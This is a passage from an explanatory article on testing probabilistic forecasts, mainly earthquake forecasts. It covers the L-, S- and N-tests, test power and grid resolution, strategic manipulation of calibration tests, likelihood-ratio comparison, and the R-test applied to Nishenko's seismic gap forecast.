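The 60% forecast has the highest p-value and the lowest log-likelihood. It predicted twice as many misses as there were, but the L-test penalizes a forecast only when there are more misses than predicted.

This can be proved one outcome at a time. For any outcome, two forecasts with the same ranking agree on which outcomes are at least as likely. The more uniform forecast gives those outcomes the same total probability or less, so it has at least as much left for the less likely outcomes. That remainder is the quantile score. Since the more uniform forecast scores at least as well on every outcome, it also scores at least as well on average, whatever the true distribution is.

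Earthquake forecasts often differ in how they rank outcomes, so Heinrich and colleagues also ran simulations that didn't require the models to share a ranking. They set up 100 bins with independent Poisson counts and four models. The most uniform model expected 0.6 events in every bin. In the least uniform, the expected number rose steadily from 0.15 in the first bin to 0.75 in the last. They simulated 1,000 records from each model and tested all four models on them. Whichever model generated the records, the L-test rejected the more uniform models less often than the less uniform ones.

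In this simulation the more uniform models also expected more events in total, from 45 for the least uniform to 60 for the most. A second simulation used four maps with the same expected total but with event rates that rose from one side to the other with varying steepness. It also fixed the number of events in each simulated record, as the S-test does. The bias remained, so it affects the S-test too.

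A Poisson distribution with a higher mean is more uniform, so the theorem helps explain why forecasts of too many earthquakes tend to pass the L-test. It also helps explain an earlier finding from New Zealand, cited by Heinrich and colleagues, that models could pass while greatly underestimating the number of earthquakes in the most active regions, because these models are also too uniform.

The two-sided test they recommend rejects a forecast if the share of lower simulated values is below 0.025 or above 0.975. In both simulations, this test rejected the true model less often than any other model. On the 40 questions, it would reject the 60% forecast, because that forecast gives 8 or fewer misses a probability of only 0.006. If the real chances are 80% and 20%, the two-sided test would reject the 60% forecast in about 73% of such records, while the one-sided test would almost never reject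 it.

However, the two-sided test doesn't rank the forecasts that pass. The sharp forecast now passes, because its probability of 0.042 is above the new lower threshold of 0.025. The 80% and 70% forecasts also pass. The result for the even-odds forecast still doesn't depend on the outcomes. The climatological forecaster also passes as often as the ideal forecaster, since both state true distributions.

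Heinrich-Mertsching, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2021) left the theorem and the L-test simulations out of the later version of the study, *Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules*. There they focus on new proper scores for patterns of events, and recommend the log score whenever it is available for all the competing models. The omission doesn't weaken the theorem, since anyone can check the proof by hand.

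### Every forecast faces a different null hypothesis

Even an unbiased consistency test would not give p-values that we could use to rank models. Bray and Schoenberg explain that the L-test of each model uses that model as the null hypothesis. The log-likelihood may have very different distributions under models A and B, so A can have the higher likelihood and still be rejected when B is not.

In the 40-question example, the sharp forecast fails the check because its expected log-likelihood is −13.00 and its actual one is −21.79. The even-odds forecast passes because its expected and actual log-likelihoods are both −27.73, which is lower than the sharp forecast's −21.79. The check is like judging two runners by whether each beat their own predicted time. A runner who predicts 40 minutes and takes 42 fails, and one who predicts 60 and takes 58 passes, but the first runner is much faster.

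Bray and Schoenberg describe part of an analysis of the California earthquake contest in which a forecast by the seismologists Shen, Jackson and Kagan had the highest likelihood of five models but the lowest L-test p-value. These results do not conflict, because the likelihoods show which model gave the most probability to the earthquakes that occurred, while each p-value shows how far a model's likelihood fell below what would be expected under that model. Bray and Schoenberg recall a meeting of the Seismological Society of America where even seismologists with a good knowledge of statistics misread results of this kind as "somewhat mixed", although one model clearly had the higher likelihood.

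Another reason not to rank forecasts by p-value is that a true forecast with continuous outcomes is equally likely to produce any p-value between 0 and 1. A p-value of 0.9 is no better than one of 0.3, because a true forecast has a 30% chance of producing 0.3 or less.

The ideal and climatological forecasts are both true, so if we apply the L-test to a long record, the climatological forecaster has about an even chance of getting the higher p-value, and more data does not change this. The ideal forecaster's expected lead in log-likelihood, however, grows by 0.35 with every observation. After 40 observations, the ideal forecaster has the higher log-likelihood in more than 99% of records.

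### Few events and many cells

A false forecast can also pass because the test has low power. If the real chances are 80% and 20%, the L-test rejects the sharp forecast 56% of the time with 40 questions, but only 12% of the time with 10.

Seismologists often have this problem because large earthquakes are rare. After the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan, many researchers tested whether large earthquakes cluster worldwide or occur independently at a steady rate. Dimer de Oliveira (2012), in *Power of earthquake cluster detection tests*, pointed out that these researchers had neglected the power of their tests. He constructed a clustered process, applied the usual tests to it, and examined the p-values. He concluded that large earthquakes are too infrequent, and the catalogs too short, for the tests to settle the question. Failing to reject steady, independent occurrence was therefore weak evidence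 for it.

Dividing the map too finely can reduce power further. Bayona and colleagues report that the standard grid for California has 391,782 bins once each cell is divided into magnitude intervals. Almost all of these bins contain no earthquakes in any test period, and most of the others contain one. Molchan (2011) argues in *On the Testing of Seismicity Models* that the likelihood method loses much of its value under these conditions.

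Whether a forecast passes the spatial test can depend on the size of the map's cells. Suppose a forecast spreads earthquakes evenly over 10,000 equal cells, and 20 earthquakes occur, all in the northern half of the map and each in a separate cell. The forecast passes because every cell has the same forecast rate, so the log-likelihood is the same as if those 20 cells had been scattered over the whole map. If we merged the cells into two, one for each half, the same test would reject the forecast, because the chance of all 20 earthquakes falling in the same half would be about two in a million if the forecast were true.

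Molchan's general argument distinguishes two cases. When every cell contains many events, the log-likelihood per event (for a fixed total) is approximately the negative of

ρ = Σ p̂ ln(p̂ / p)

where p̂ is the share of events that occurred in a cell and p is the share the forecast gave it. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the two sets of shares are identical. A forecast with the wrong shares will therefore fail once there are enough events. In the example with two halves, p̂ is 1 for the north and 0 for the south, so ρ is ln 2, or 0.69.

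When no cell contains more than one event, the test result depends only on the average logarithm of the forecast density at the places where events occurred. Many different true distributions produce the same average. Molchan shows that if the true distribution is one of these, the false forecast will pass more than half the time, even with an unlimited number of events.

He recommends larger cells that make physical sense, so that each contains a reasonable number of events. He also argues that a finer grid makes the results depend more on the assumption that counts in different cells are independent, which is doubtful for earthquakes. A rejection may then reflect clustering rather than errors in the map's long-term rates, which the test was meant to check. But with larger cells, a test cannot detect errors in how a forecast distributes earthquakes within each cell. The right size depends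 on how much spatial detail the user needs.

Asim, Hainzl and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical power of spatial earthquake forecast tests*, measured how grid size affects the S-test. They tested an obviously false forecast that spread earthquakes uniformly over the globe. Khawaja, Hainzl and colleagues (2022) said in an earlier presentation of the work, *Effects of Spatial Grid Resolution on the Statistical Power of Testing*, that they used GEAR1, a global model of earthquake rates, as the true distribution.

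The test needed more than 32,000 earthquakes to reliably reject the uniform forecast on the conventional high-resolution grid, which has millions of cells. It would take about 300 years to record that many earthquakes of magnitude 5.95 or more. The test lost its power when the cells were so small that nearly every earthquake was the only one in its cell.

They then tried a grid based on past earthquakes. A method called Quadtree repeatedly divided map squares into four smaller squares wherever there had been enough earthquakes to justify the detail, so active regions had small cells and quiet regions had large ones. On this grid, the S-test reached its maximum power with as few as eight earthquakes. The 2022 presentation gave the figure as 16, but both numbers are far below 32,000.

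Eight earthquakes may not be enough for spatial tests in general. A uniform map of the world is very easy to reject because most large earthquakes occur along tectonic plate boundaries. Two serious models differ much less from each other and from the truth. The study shows that passing a test on a very fine grid may mean almost nothing, since even the uniform forecast would pass with any realistic number of earthquakes.

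### What consistency tests can find and comparisons cannot

Consistency tests are still useful, even though they are a poor way to choose between forecasts, because a comparison can only identify the best of the submitted forecasts, and all of them may be bad.

Suppose two forecasts give expected counts of 10 and 15 earthquakes in a region, and 30 occur. With Poisson counts, the second forecast gave this outcome about 1,300 times the probability the first did, so it wins the comparison easily. It also fails the N-test, because it gives 30 or more earthquakes a probability of only about 0.0004. An engineer who used it to set building standards would be planning for half the number of earthquakes that occurred. The comparison does not reveal this error, even when one forecast wins by a wide margin.

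A comparison also cannot reveal an error that both forecasts share. Molchan notes that areas where two models are identical contribute nothing to the difference between their log-likelihoods. If two models give the same forecast for part of a region because both use the same outdated fault map, only the rest of the region affects the comparison. A consistency test of either model includes that part, although it may lack the power to detect the error.

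These tests are also useful before a contest begins. Werner and colleagues tested the Italian forecasts on past earthquakes partly to confirm that each was what its modelers intended and to separate ineffective models from potentially good ones. They list several possible reasons for a poor result, including software errors, low-quality data and modelers misunderstanding what they were supposed to forecast. Seismologists want to rule these out before treating a failure as evidence against a theory of earthquakes. Comparing two forecasts would not necessarily reveal such problems, since a forecast with a software error can still beat a poor rival.

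In tests of this kind, a failure is more informative than a pass. Werner and colleagues point out that modelers had usually tuned their forecasts on some or all of the same past earthquakes, so a good result may show only that a model can fit the data it was tuned on. A forecast that fails even on those data has a problem that needs explaining.

A forecast that fails a test can still be the better of two. No forecast is exactly right, so even a useful one will fail a powerful test once there is enough data. Suppose the sharp forecaster answered 400 questions and kept missing at the same rate. There would be 80 misses instead of the expected 40, and the L-test would reject the forecast overwhelmingly. Yet the sharp forecast's lead over the even-odds forecast would have grown from 5.9 to 59 on the log scale. The right response would be to correct the overconfidence. Switching to the even-odds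 forecast because it passed would discard what the sharp forecaster knew about which events were likely.

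## Can an ignorant forecaster pass the test?

So far the forecasters have said what they believe, but someone who wants a contract or a reputation may instead choose forecasts to pass the test. Olszewski (2015) calls the study of this problem "strategic hypothesis testing" in the survey *Calibration and Expert Testing*. The field's central result is that a person who knows nothing about the events can pass a very wide range of single-forecaster tests. Passing becomes much harder when a well-informed rival answers the same questions.

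### Calibration without knowledge

A very weak test compares the average forecast with the share of days on which it rained. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a rule that passes it in any climate. The forecaster says 50% on the first day, then 100% whenever their past forecasts have been too low on average and 0% whenever they have been too high. In effect, they predict that each day will be like the day before. The sum of the forecasts stays within 0.5 of the number of rainy days, so after 100 days the two averages differ by only 0.005.

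A calibration test is harder to fool because it groups the days by forecast. One common measure is the calibration score

K = Σ (n(d)/T) × |a(d) − d|

where T is the number of days, n(d) is the number of days with forecast d, and a(d) is the share of those days on which it rained. Zero is perfect. In the 40-question example, the sharp forecast scores 0.10 and the even-odds forecast scores 0.

Any fixed rule can fail this test. If it rained on exactly the days when the rule gave a chance below 50%, every group of forecasts would be wrong by at least 50 percentage points. But in a 1998 paper, published seven years after the technical report, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can be calibrated in the long run whatever the weather. Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that many journals rejected the paper without review because the result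 "cannot be true".

### The proof as a game

Hart's 1995 proof uses a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker" who decides each day whether it rains. Both remember all past weather and forecasts, and they choose at the same time. The forecaster wants a low calibration score and the rainmaker wants a high one.

If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, including the chances it gives to rain, the game would be easy, because the forecaster could announce each day's chance, rounded to the nearest 10%. On days with a forecast of 70%, the true chance would be between 65% and 75%. Over enough such days, the share with rain should come within 5 points of the average chance, so it should be between 60% and 80%, at most 10 points from the forecast.

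The real forecaster doesn't know the strategy, so the argument uses John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which applies to two-player games with a finite number of strategies in which the players may randomize. According to the theorem, if one player has a good reply to every strategy the opponent could use, that player also has a single strategy that does at least as well against all of them.

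Matching pennies is a small example. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first player wins if the coins match. If she knew how often her opponent showed heads, she could win at least half the time by always showing the side he shows more often. The theorem implies that she can guarantee the same without knowing anything about him, and tossing her coin does this.

Hart points out that this kind of inference is usually invalid. For example, every child has a mother, but it doesn't follow that one woman is the mother of every child. The inference holds here because the game is finite and the players can randomize. In Hart's version, the forecaster's expected calibration score is at most 1/N after N³ days, so 1,000 days are enough to bring it to 0.1 or below, and 8,000 to bring it to 0.05 or below. The argument proves only that a suitable strategy exists, but other researchers have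 published explicit procedures.

### Stricter tests of one forecaster

A tester can add further checks. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give the example of weather that alternates between two dry days and two wet ones. A forecast of 50% every day is calibrated overall, and on odd and even days separately, yet it always rains after two dry days. A tester could catch this forecaster by checking the days that follow two dry days. But Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed in 2003 that a strategic forecaster who randomizes can pass an infinite list of such checks, including every check that a computer program could carry out.

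In the same year, Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result. If a test ends after a fixed number of periods and a true forecast passes it at least 95% of the time, then some random strategy that requires no knowledge of the events also passes it at least 95% of the time, on every possible sequence of outcomes. The proof uses the same game, with the forecaster winning by passing the test. A forecaster who knew how nature generated the outcomes could pass by stating the true probabilities, and the minimax theorem then implies that a single random strategy works against every process.

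The result rests on several assumptions:

- The tester sees only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made, and not what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently.
- The test rarely rejects a true forecast, whatever the true process is.
- The forecaster knows the test and may randomize.

Olszewski and Sandroni dropped the fixed time limit, so the tester can collect data indefinitely and reject the forecaster at any point, but an ignorant forecaster can still pass. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much either. Foster and Vohra note that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known tests, and the theorem covers mixtures too.

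Some tests can be passed without randomizing. The even-odds forecast, for example, always passes the L-test if ties count in its favor.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, use a contract to explain the practical problem. Suppose Alice offers Bob a fee worth 1 to him for a forecast, with a penalty worth 10 if it fails a test that rejects true forecasts 5% of the time. If Bob knows the true process, he expects to gain 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so he accepts. If he knows nothing but can pass the test 95% of the time by randomizing, he expects the same gain and also accepts. Alice therefore can't tell from his decision whether he knows the process. If Bob couldn't manipulate the test, he would refuse when ignorant, provided he judged the contract by its worst case.

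A calibration test can stop an expert from overstating what they know, but not from withholding it. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that when the process has stable long-run statistics, the sets of forecasts that can pass are those an expert could produce by averaging together some of the truthful forecasts. If the true chances are 80% for half the events and 20% for the rest, an expert can pass by saying 50% every time, but not by replacing the 80% and 20% with 90% and 10%.

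### Ways round the result

Each way around the problem gives up one of the assumptions. The tester can demand a complete theory in advance, with a probability for every event after every possible history. Olszewski and Sandroni's 2009 test uses such a theory. The test passes the true theory with probability one, and every random strategy fails it on some sequences of outcomes. However, Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an ignorant expert is likely to meet one of these sequences, and they don't confidently recommend the test. A version that can reject a theory in finite time may need an extremely long time to do so.

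The tester can also restrict which processes they consider possible. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) considers processes that a forecaster can learn from data, after which new data barely change the long-run predictions. Repeated tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are an example. The expert must name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An informed expert passes this test and an uninformed one can't manipulate it, but the test will wrongly reject a true theory outside the permitted class. Similarly, the economist Colin Stewart shows that a tester with prior beliefs about the process can generally test experts effectively, provided that the test may reject true experts in cases the tester considers improbable.

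Lance Fortnow and Vohra instead limited the forecaster's computing power. In their test, the outcomes can encode a large number followed by its factors. The test fails anyone who gave a low probability to a correct list of factors that then appeared. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities rarely fails, because outcomes with a low true probability rarely occur. An ignorant forecaster would have to factor the numbers, and there is no known fast method for doing this on ordinary computers. This protection is specific to tests built for the purpose and doesn't make an ordinary calibration test any harder to pass.

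A proper score doesn't solve the problem of testing a single forecaster either. Foster and Vohra consider a test that passes a forecaster whose logarithmic score matches the best possible for the process, but the tester would need to know that best score in advance. They conclude that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters, but not for validating one against an unknown process.

### An informed rival

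*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) studies two forecasters, one of whom knows the true process. Its test picks the forecaster with the higher likelihood. Either the test identifies the informed forecaster with high probability, or the other's forecasts are close to the true ones on all but a limited number of occasions. That limit depends on the precision required and is the same for every process and strategy. In the second case, a wrong choice does little harm because the two forecasts are nearly the same.

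Randomizing no longer helps the ignorant forecaster. Suppose the chance of rain is 80%, and the informed forecaster says 80% while the ignorant one says 50%. The ratio of the ignorant forecaster's likelihood to the informed one's starts at 1. Rain multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the expected multiplier is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1. The expected multiplier would also be 1 if the ignorant forecaster said 30% or 95%, or picked a number at random. The ratio's expected value therefore stays at 1 whatever the ignorant forecaster does, and the chance that the ratio is 20 or more at the end of the test is at most 5%. Usually the ratio shrinks, and after 40 days like this one, it would typically be about 1/2,200.

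This doesn't contradict the minimax argument. Suppose nature tosses a coin every morning to decide whether the chance of rain will be 90% or 10%. To someone who can't see the coin, the chance is exactly 50%, so a single-forecaster test can't reject a forecast of 50%, just as no test could reject the climatological forecaster in the earlier simulation. But a comparison with a rival who sees the coin depends on which chance nature chose, and the rival's expected lead is 0.37 log units a day.

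Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test (*Testing Multiple Forecasters*, 2008) adapts the calibration test by grouping periods according to the combination of forecasts the experts gave. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% and another puts it at 30%. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of the months with this pair of forecasts, so if the disagreement keeps recurring, at least one expert must fail.

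In the 40-question example, the even-odds forecaster is perfectly calibrated when tested alone. But on the 20 questions where the sharp forecaster said 90%, the event happened 80% of the time, so the even-odds forecast of 50% is off by 30 points and the sharp forecast by only 10.

An expert who knows the true process passes the cross-calibration test with probability one, whatever the other forecasters do. If such an expert is present, an ignorant forecaster fails for all but a small set of true processes. The set is small in the topological sense, so those processes are not necessarily improbable. Feinberg and Stewart acknowledge that their test, unlike the likelihood comparison, has no uniform limit on the time it needs. It also needs a lot of data, because two forecasters who each choose from ten levels can produce 100 combinations of forecasts, and three can produce 1,000.

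### An axiomatic case for the likelihood ratio

Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, ask which comparison test we should want in the first place. Their test gives each forecaster a rank between 0 and 1, and the two ranks add up to 1. They propose three axioms, illustrated here with a rank of 0.1:

- Anonymity. If the forecasters swap their forecasts, they also swap ranks.
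- Error-freeness. Take any set of outcome sequences on which a forecaster's rank settles below 0.1. The forecaster must have given that set at most a ninth of the probability the rival gave it.
- Reasonableness. Suppose a forecaster gave some set of sequences less than a ninth of the rival's probability. Then by the rival's own forecasts, there must be some chance that one of these sequences occurs and the forecaster's rank settles below 0.1.

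For a rank of ε below one half, the one-ninth figure becomes ε/(1 − ε). A test that always gives both forecasters 0.5 is error-free but not reasonable.

The test that satisfies all three axioms gives the first forecaster a rank of

f / (f + g)

where f and g are the two forecasters' likelihoods. On the 40 questions, the sharp forecast gets a rank of 0.997. Any other anonymous and reasonable test whose long-run ranks differ from these will violate error-freeness for some pair of forecasters.

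Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test can pick a clear winner on the evidence of a single day. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a 100% chance on the first day and another gives it 50%. It rains, and they agree on every later day. The first forecaster's likelihood will always be twice the second's, so the test picks the first. Kavaler and Smorodinsky's test gives them ranks of 2/3 and 1/3. Kavaler and Smorodinsky's earlier paper, *On comparison of experts* (2017), allows only three verdicts: one forecaster, the other, or undecided. The likelihood-ratio test in that paper picks a winner only if the ratio grows without limit, and they prove that an error-free test must sometimes stay undecided.

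The uniqueness result applies only to the value the ranks eventually settle on, so two tests can satisfy the axioms and still give different ranks after 40 questions. The axioms also compare forecasters by the probabilities they gave to sequences of outcomes. This comes close to assuming a likelihood ratio from the start, so someone who prefers the Brier score has no obvious reason to accept the axioms.

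Kavaler and Smorodinsky also prove that the ranking is fast. If one forecaster is right and the other's forecasts differ appreciably on more than K occasions, the informed forecaster's rank will very probably end up close to 1. K depends on the required precision but is the same for every pair of forecasters. The paper doesn't calculate K, but a standard bound shows that about 900 disagreements of 10 percentage points or more are always enough to give the informed forecaster a rank above 0.95 with a probability of at least 95%. If the forecasts differ by at least 40 points, as the sharp and even-odds forecasts do, 54 disagreements are enough.

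### When neither forecaster is informed

All these guarantees of finding the better-informed forecaster assume that one of the two knows the true process. If neither does, the likelihood ratio still ranks them. In Kavaler and Smorodinsky's example, a fair coin determines whether it rains each day, while one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. After 20 days, the first forecaster's likelihood will typically be about 18,000 times the second's. This ranking is right, but a rank near 1 doesn't show that the winner knows anything about the weather.

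According to Foster and Vohra, *Manipulability of Comparative Tests* (Sandroni and Olszewski, 2009) shows that strategic forecasters can manipulate tests meant to select a forecaster who knows the truth. Even if none of the forecasters knows it, they can, without coordinating, produce false forecasts that pass however events turn out. A forecaster who knows both the rival's method and the scoring rule effectively faces a known test, as in the single-forecaster case.

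Feinberg and Stewart have a partial remedy. Under a strict version of cross-calibration, two ignorant forecasters who randomize independently can't both pass, except on a set of outcome sequences that is small in the same technical sense. But one of them may still pass, and both can if they coordinate their random choices. The strict version can also fail an expert who knows the truth.

A forecaster who sees the rival's forecasts first has a further advantage. *Calibeating* (2022) proves that such a forecaster can be calibrated and also beat the rival's Brier score by the rival's calibration error, whatever the rival knows. The sharp forecast's calibration error, measured in squared distance, is 0.01. Someone who knew nothing about the 40 events but learned to replace its 90% with 80% and its 10% with 20% would improve its average Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. The copier would win the comparison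 while relying entirely on the sharp forecaster's knowledge of which events were likely. An organizer who wants to know which forecaster has that knowledge should therefore collect both forecasts before showing either forecaster the other's.

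## Running the ratio test

When one of two forecasters knows the true process, the likelihood ratio will usually pick out that forecaster. The ratio test, or R-test, adds a judgment about how large the ratio should be. Its statistic is the logarithm of the ratio,

R = L(A) − L(B)

where L(A) and L(B) are the log-likelihoods of forecasts A and B on the same outcomes. A positive R favors A and a negative R favors B. In the 40-question example R is 5.93, which is a likelihood ratio of about 377 to 1 in favor of the sharp forecast.

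### The formula for three kinds of forecast

For yes/no events, the formula is

R = Σ [ c ln(pA/pB) + (1 − c) ln((1 − pA)/(1 − pB)) ]

where pA and pB are the two forecasts' probabilities for an event, and c is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. In the example, every question on which the sharp forecast leaned the right way adds ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.588, and every miss subtracts ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.609. With 32 correct leans and 8 misses, the sum is 18.81 − 12.88 = 5.93. One miss wipes out the gain from nearly three correct leans.

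Rong and colleagues rearrange the same sum in a way that shows more clearly what determines the result when events are rare. R starts at Σ ln((1 − pA)/(1 − pB)), its value if no events occur. Each event then adds the logarithm of the ratio of A's odds to B's odds for that event. If A gives many zones high probabilities and B gives them lower ones, R therefore starts well below zero, and it gets back to zero only if enough events occur in zones where A's odds are higher than B's.

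For Poisson counts in bins, the factorial terms in the two log-likelihoods cancel and leave

R = Σ ω ln(λA/λB) − (ΛA − ΛB)

where ω is the number of events in a bin, λA and λB are the expected numbers there, and ΛA and ΛB are the expected totals over all bins. Suppose A expects 4 earthquakes in the north of a region and 1 in the south, while B expects 2 in each. Three strike the north and one the south. The northern earthquakes add 3 ln 2, or 2.08, the southern one subtracts 0.69, and A loses a further 1 because it expected one more earthquake in total than B. R is 0.39, a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 to 1.

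Some forecasts give a rate for every point on the map instead of a number for each bin. Jackson derives the formula for these by shrinking the bins until none can hold more than one event:

R = Σ ln(λA(x)/λB(x)) − (ΛA − ΛB)

Here the sum runs over the events that occurred, and λ(x) is a forecast's rate at the place, time and magnitude of each. Jackson preferred this version because, with large regions, a small error in an earthquake's location can move it across a boundary between two very different probabilities, and because an earthquake just outside a high-probability region is a "strong temptation to bend the boundaries". Brehmer, Gneiting and colleagues (2021) confirm in *Using scoring functions to evaluate point process forecasts* that this kind of comparison does not need bins, which discard the forecasts' information about locations within each bin.

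### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Neyman and Pearson (1933) gave a reason to compare two forecasts by their likelihood ratio rather than by some other number calculated from the outcomes. When a simple hypothesis is tested against a simple alternative, the likelihood-ratio test is "a most-powerful test" among all tests with the same significance level (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Neyman-Pearson lemma*). A hypothesis is simple if it fixes the probability of every possible outcome and leaves no parameters to estimate, as forecasts A and B both do.

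A version of the example with only five questions shows why the lemma is true. The even-odds forecast is the null hypothesis, and the sharp forecast is the alternative. There are 32 possible records of five answers, and the even-odds forecast gives each a probability of 1/32, or about 0.031. To set up a test, we list the records that will lead us to reject the even-odds forecast. At the 0.05 level, their total probability under that forecast can be at most 0.05, so we can list only one.

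We want that record to be as likely as possible when the sharp forecast is true. The best choice is the record with no misses, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The test's power is therefore 59% with this record on the list. With any other record it is at most 7%, the probability of each record with exactly one miss.

In most problems the null hypothesis gives different records different probabilities. Each record on the list then uses up some of the 0.05, in proportion to its probability under the null, and adds its probability under the alternative to the power. We get the most power by starting with the records that add the most power per unit of null probability, which are the ones with the highest likelihood ratio. If a list left out a record with a higher ratio than one it included, we could swap equal amounts of null probability between them and gain power without using more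 of the 0.05.

The ratio test can be much more powerful than goodness-of-fit tests. With 40 questions, a ratio test at the 0.05 level rejects the even-odds forecast when there are 14 misses or fewer, which happens more than 99.999% of the time if the sharp forecast is true. In that case, the L-test would never reject the even-odds forecast, and the N-test would reject it less than once in a thousand times because the expected number of events is 20 under both forecasts. The N-test has nearly the same chance as the ratio test of wrongly rejecting the even-odds forecast.

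However, the lemma guarantees this power only when one forecast is the null hypothesis and the other is true. If neither forecast is true, another test may be more powerful. The lemma also doesn't specify which forecast should be the null, so Jackson ran the test in both directions.

### Two simulations and four verdicts

Jackson's procedure has five steps:

1. Calculate R for the outcomes that occurred.
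2. Simulate many sets of outcomes from forecast A. Score each set with both forecasts and calculate R.
3. Do the same with outcomes simulated from forecast B.
4. Find the critical value for A, which at most 5% of the R values simulated from A fall below. Reject A if the observed R is lower than this.
5. Find the critical value for B, which fewer than 5% of the R values simulated from B exceed. Reject B if the observed R is higher than this.

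The test uses each forecast both to simulate outcomes and to score the outcomes simulated from either forecast. R is usually positive for outcomes simulated from A and negative for outcomes simulated from B, because the forecast that generated the outcomes has the higher expected log-likelihood.

The test can reject A, reject B, reject both, or reject neither. When there are few events or the forecasts are similar, the simulated distributions of R under the two forecasts overlap, and the test rejects neither forecast if R falls in the overlap. When the forecasts differ strongly and there are many events, there is a gap between the distributions. An R in the gap is too low for A and too high for B, so the test rejects both.

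Simulation is slow when there are many models and many bins. *Conventional N-, L-, and R-tests of earthquake forecasting models without simulated catalogs* (Imoto, Rhoades and colleagues, 2011) replaces it with formulas for the mean and variance of R under each forecast, and assumes that R is normally distributed. For the L-test, the same approximation matched 10,000 simulated catalogs well except in the lowest and highest tenths of the distribution. The critical values lie in those tails, so the method needs a reasonable number of events.

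Imoto and colleagues applied the test to two models of earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in Kanto, the region around Tokyo. Hazmap was part of the model behind Japan's national seismic hazard maps and gave fixed long-term rates. EEPAS treated every earthquake as a possible precursor of larger ones, so its rates changed over time. Both models passed the N-test and the L-test on the earthquakes of 2004 to 2008, which numbered about 25 after allowing for errors in the magnitudes. But the ratio test rejected Hazmap with more than 95% confidence and did not reject EEPAS.

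The result is easiest to interpret when, as here, the test rejects one forecast but not the other. Even so, Imoto and colleagues warn against reading it as a failure of Hazmap, a model designed for a 30-year period. They conclude only that EEPAS contains information about a five-year period that the long-term rates lack.

### The sharp and even-odds forecasts

In the 40-question example, R depends only on the number of misses, so we can calculate its distribution under each forecast exactly, without simulation. R is 23.51 with no misses and falls by 2.20 with each miss. If the sharp forecast (A) is true, there are 4 misses on average and R averages 14.7. If the even-odds forecast (B) is true, there are 20 misses on average and R averages −20.4.

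The observed value is 5.93. A value this low has a probability of 0.042 under A, and a value this high has a probability of 0.00009 under B. The test therefore rejects both forecasts at the 0.05 level, although the outcomes favor A by 377 to 1.

The critical values are 8.13 for A and −9.45 for B, and every result between them leads to a double rejection.

| Misses out of 40 | R | Higher likelihood | Verdict of the ratio test |
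|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 8.13 or more | A | Reject B |
| **8** to 10 | **5.93** to 1.54 | A | Reject both |
| 11 to 14 | −0.66 to −7.25 | B | Reject both |
| 15 to 40 | −9.45 or less | B | Reject A |

With five questions, the test has the opposite problem, because it rejects neither forecast if there are one or two misses. It rejects B only if there are no misses, and A only if there are three or more. With 16 questions, the two critical values happen to be adjacent, so the test always rejects exactly one forecast, either B (four misses or fewer) or A (five or more). A modest increase in data can therefore move the test from sometimes rejecting neither forecast to sometimes rejecting both.

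If one of the two forecasts is true, the test rejects both about 4% of the time with 40 questions, whichever one is true. Double rejections are much more common when neither is true. The test rejects both forecasts 55% of the time if the real chances are 80% and 20%, and 75% of the time if they are 70% and 30%. A double rejection is therefore a fairly good sign that neither forecast is true.

### The test of the seismic gap forecast

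The first major use of the ratio test was on Stuart Nishenko's forecast for the Pacific Rim. Nishenko had given each of about 100 zones a probability of a "characteristic" earthquake, one of the size he considered typical of that stretch of plate boundary. Kagan and Jackson (1995), in *New Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, tested the forecast's first five years, starting in 1989. Their null hypothesis was a smoothed map of the earthquakes since 1977, with magnitudes following the Gutenberg–Richter law.

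Nishenko's probabilities added up to an expected 9.2 zones with a characteristic earthquake. Only two such earthquakes occurred, a shortfall too large to attribute to chance at the 99% confidence level.

Nishenko had not clearly stated how close an earthquake must come to the characteristic magnitude to count as a success, so Kagan and Jackson repeated the tests with several lower magnitude cut-offs. At every cut-off they tried, the forecast failed the number test, the ratio test or both at the 95% level. Where counting smaller earthquakes allowed it to pass the number test, it still failed the ratio test against the null hypothesis.

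Kagan and Jackson gave three reasons why Nishenko's forecast predicted too many earthquakes. He had chosen some zones because they had had two or more large earthquakes in earlier centuries, which biased the estimated rates upward. When he calculated how often earthquakes recurred, he left out the quiet periods before the first known earthquake and after the last. He also assumed that characteristic earthquakes accounted for all the movement in a zone, although smaller and larger ones account for much of it.

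After ten years, Rong and colleagues repeated the test on 98 zones, using two earthquake catalogs. At the characteristic magnitude, the gap forecast predicted more than 17.5 filled zones and the null hypothesis predicted 3.3. Each catalog showed five filled zones. The scores below give R, the gap forecast's log-likelihood minus that of the null.

| | First catalog (PDE) | Second catalog (CMT) |
|---|---|---|
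| R | −16 | −11 |
| Likelihood ratio in favor of the null | About 9 million to 1 | About 60,000 to 1 |
| Records simulated from the gap forecast with a lower R | Almost none | Less than 1% |
| Records simulated from the null with a higher R | About 20% | About 2.5% |

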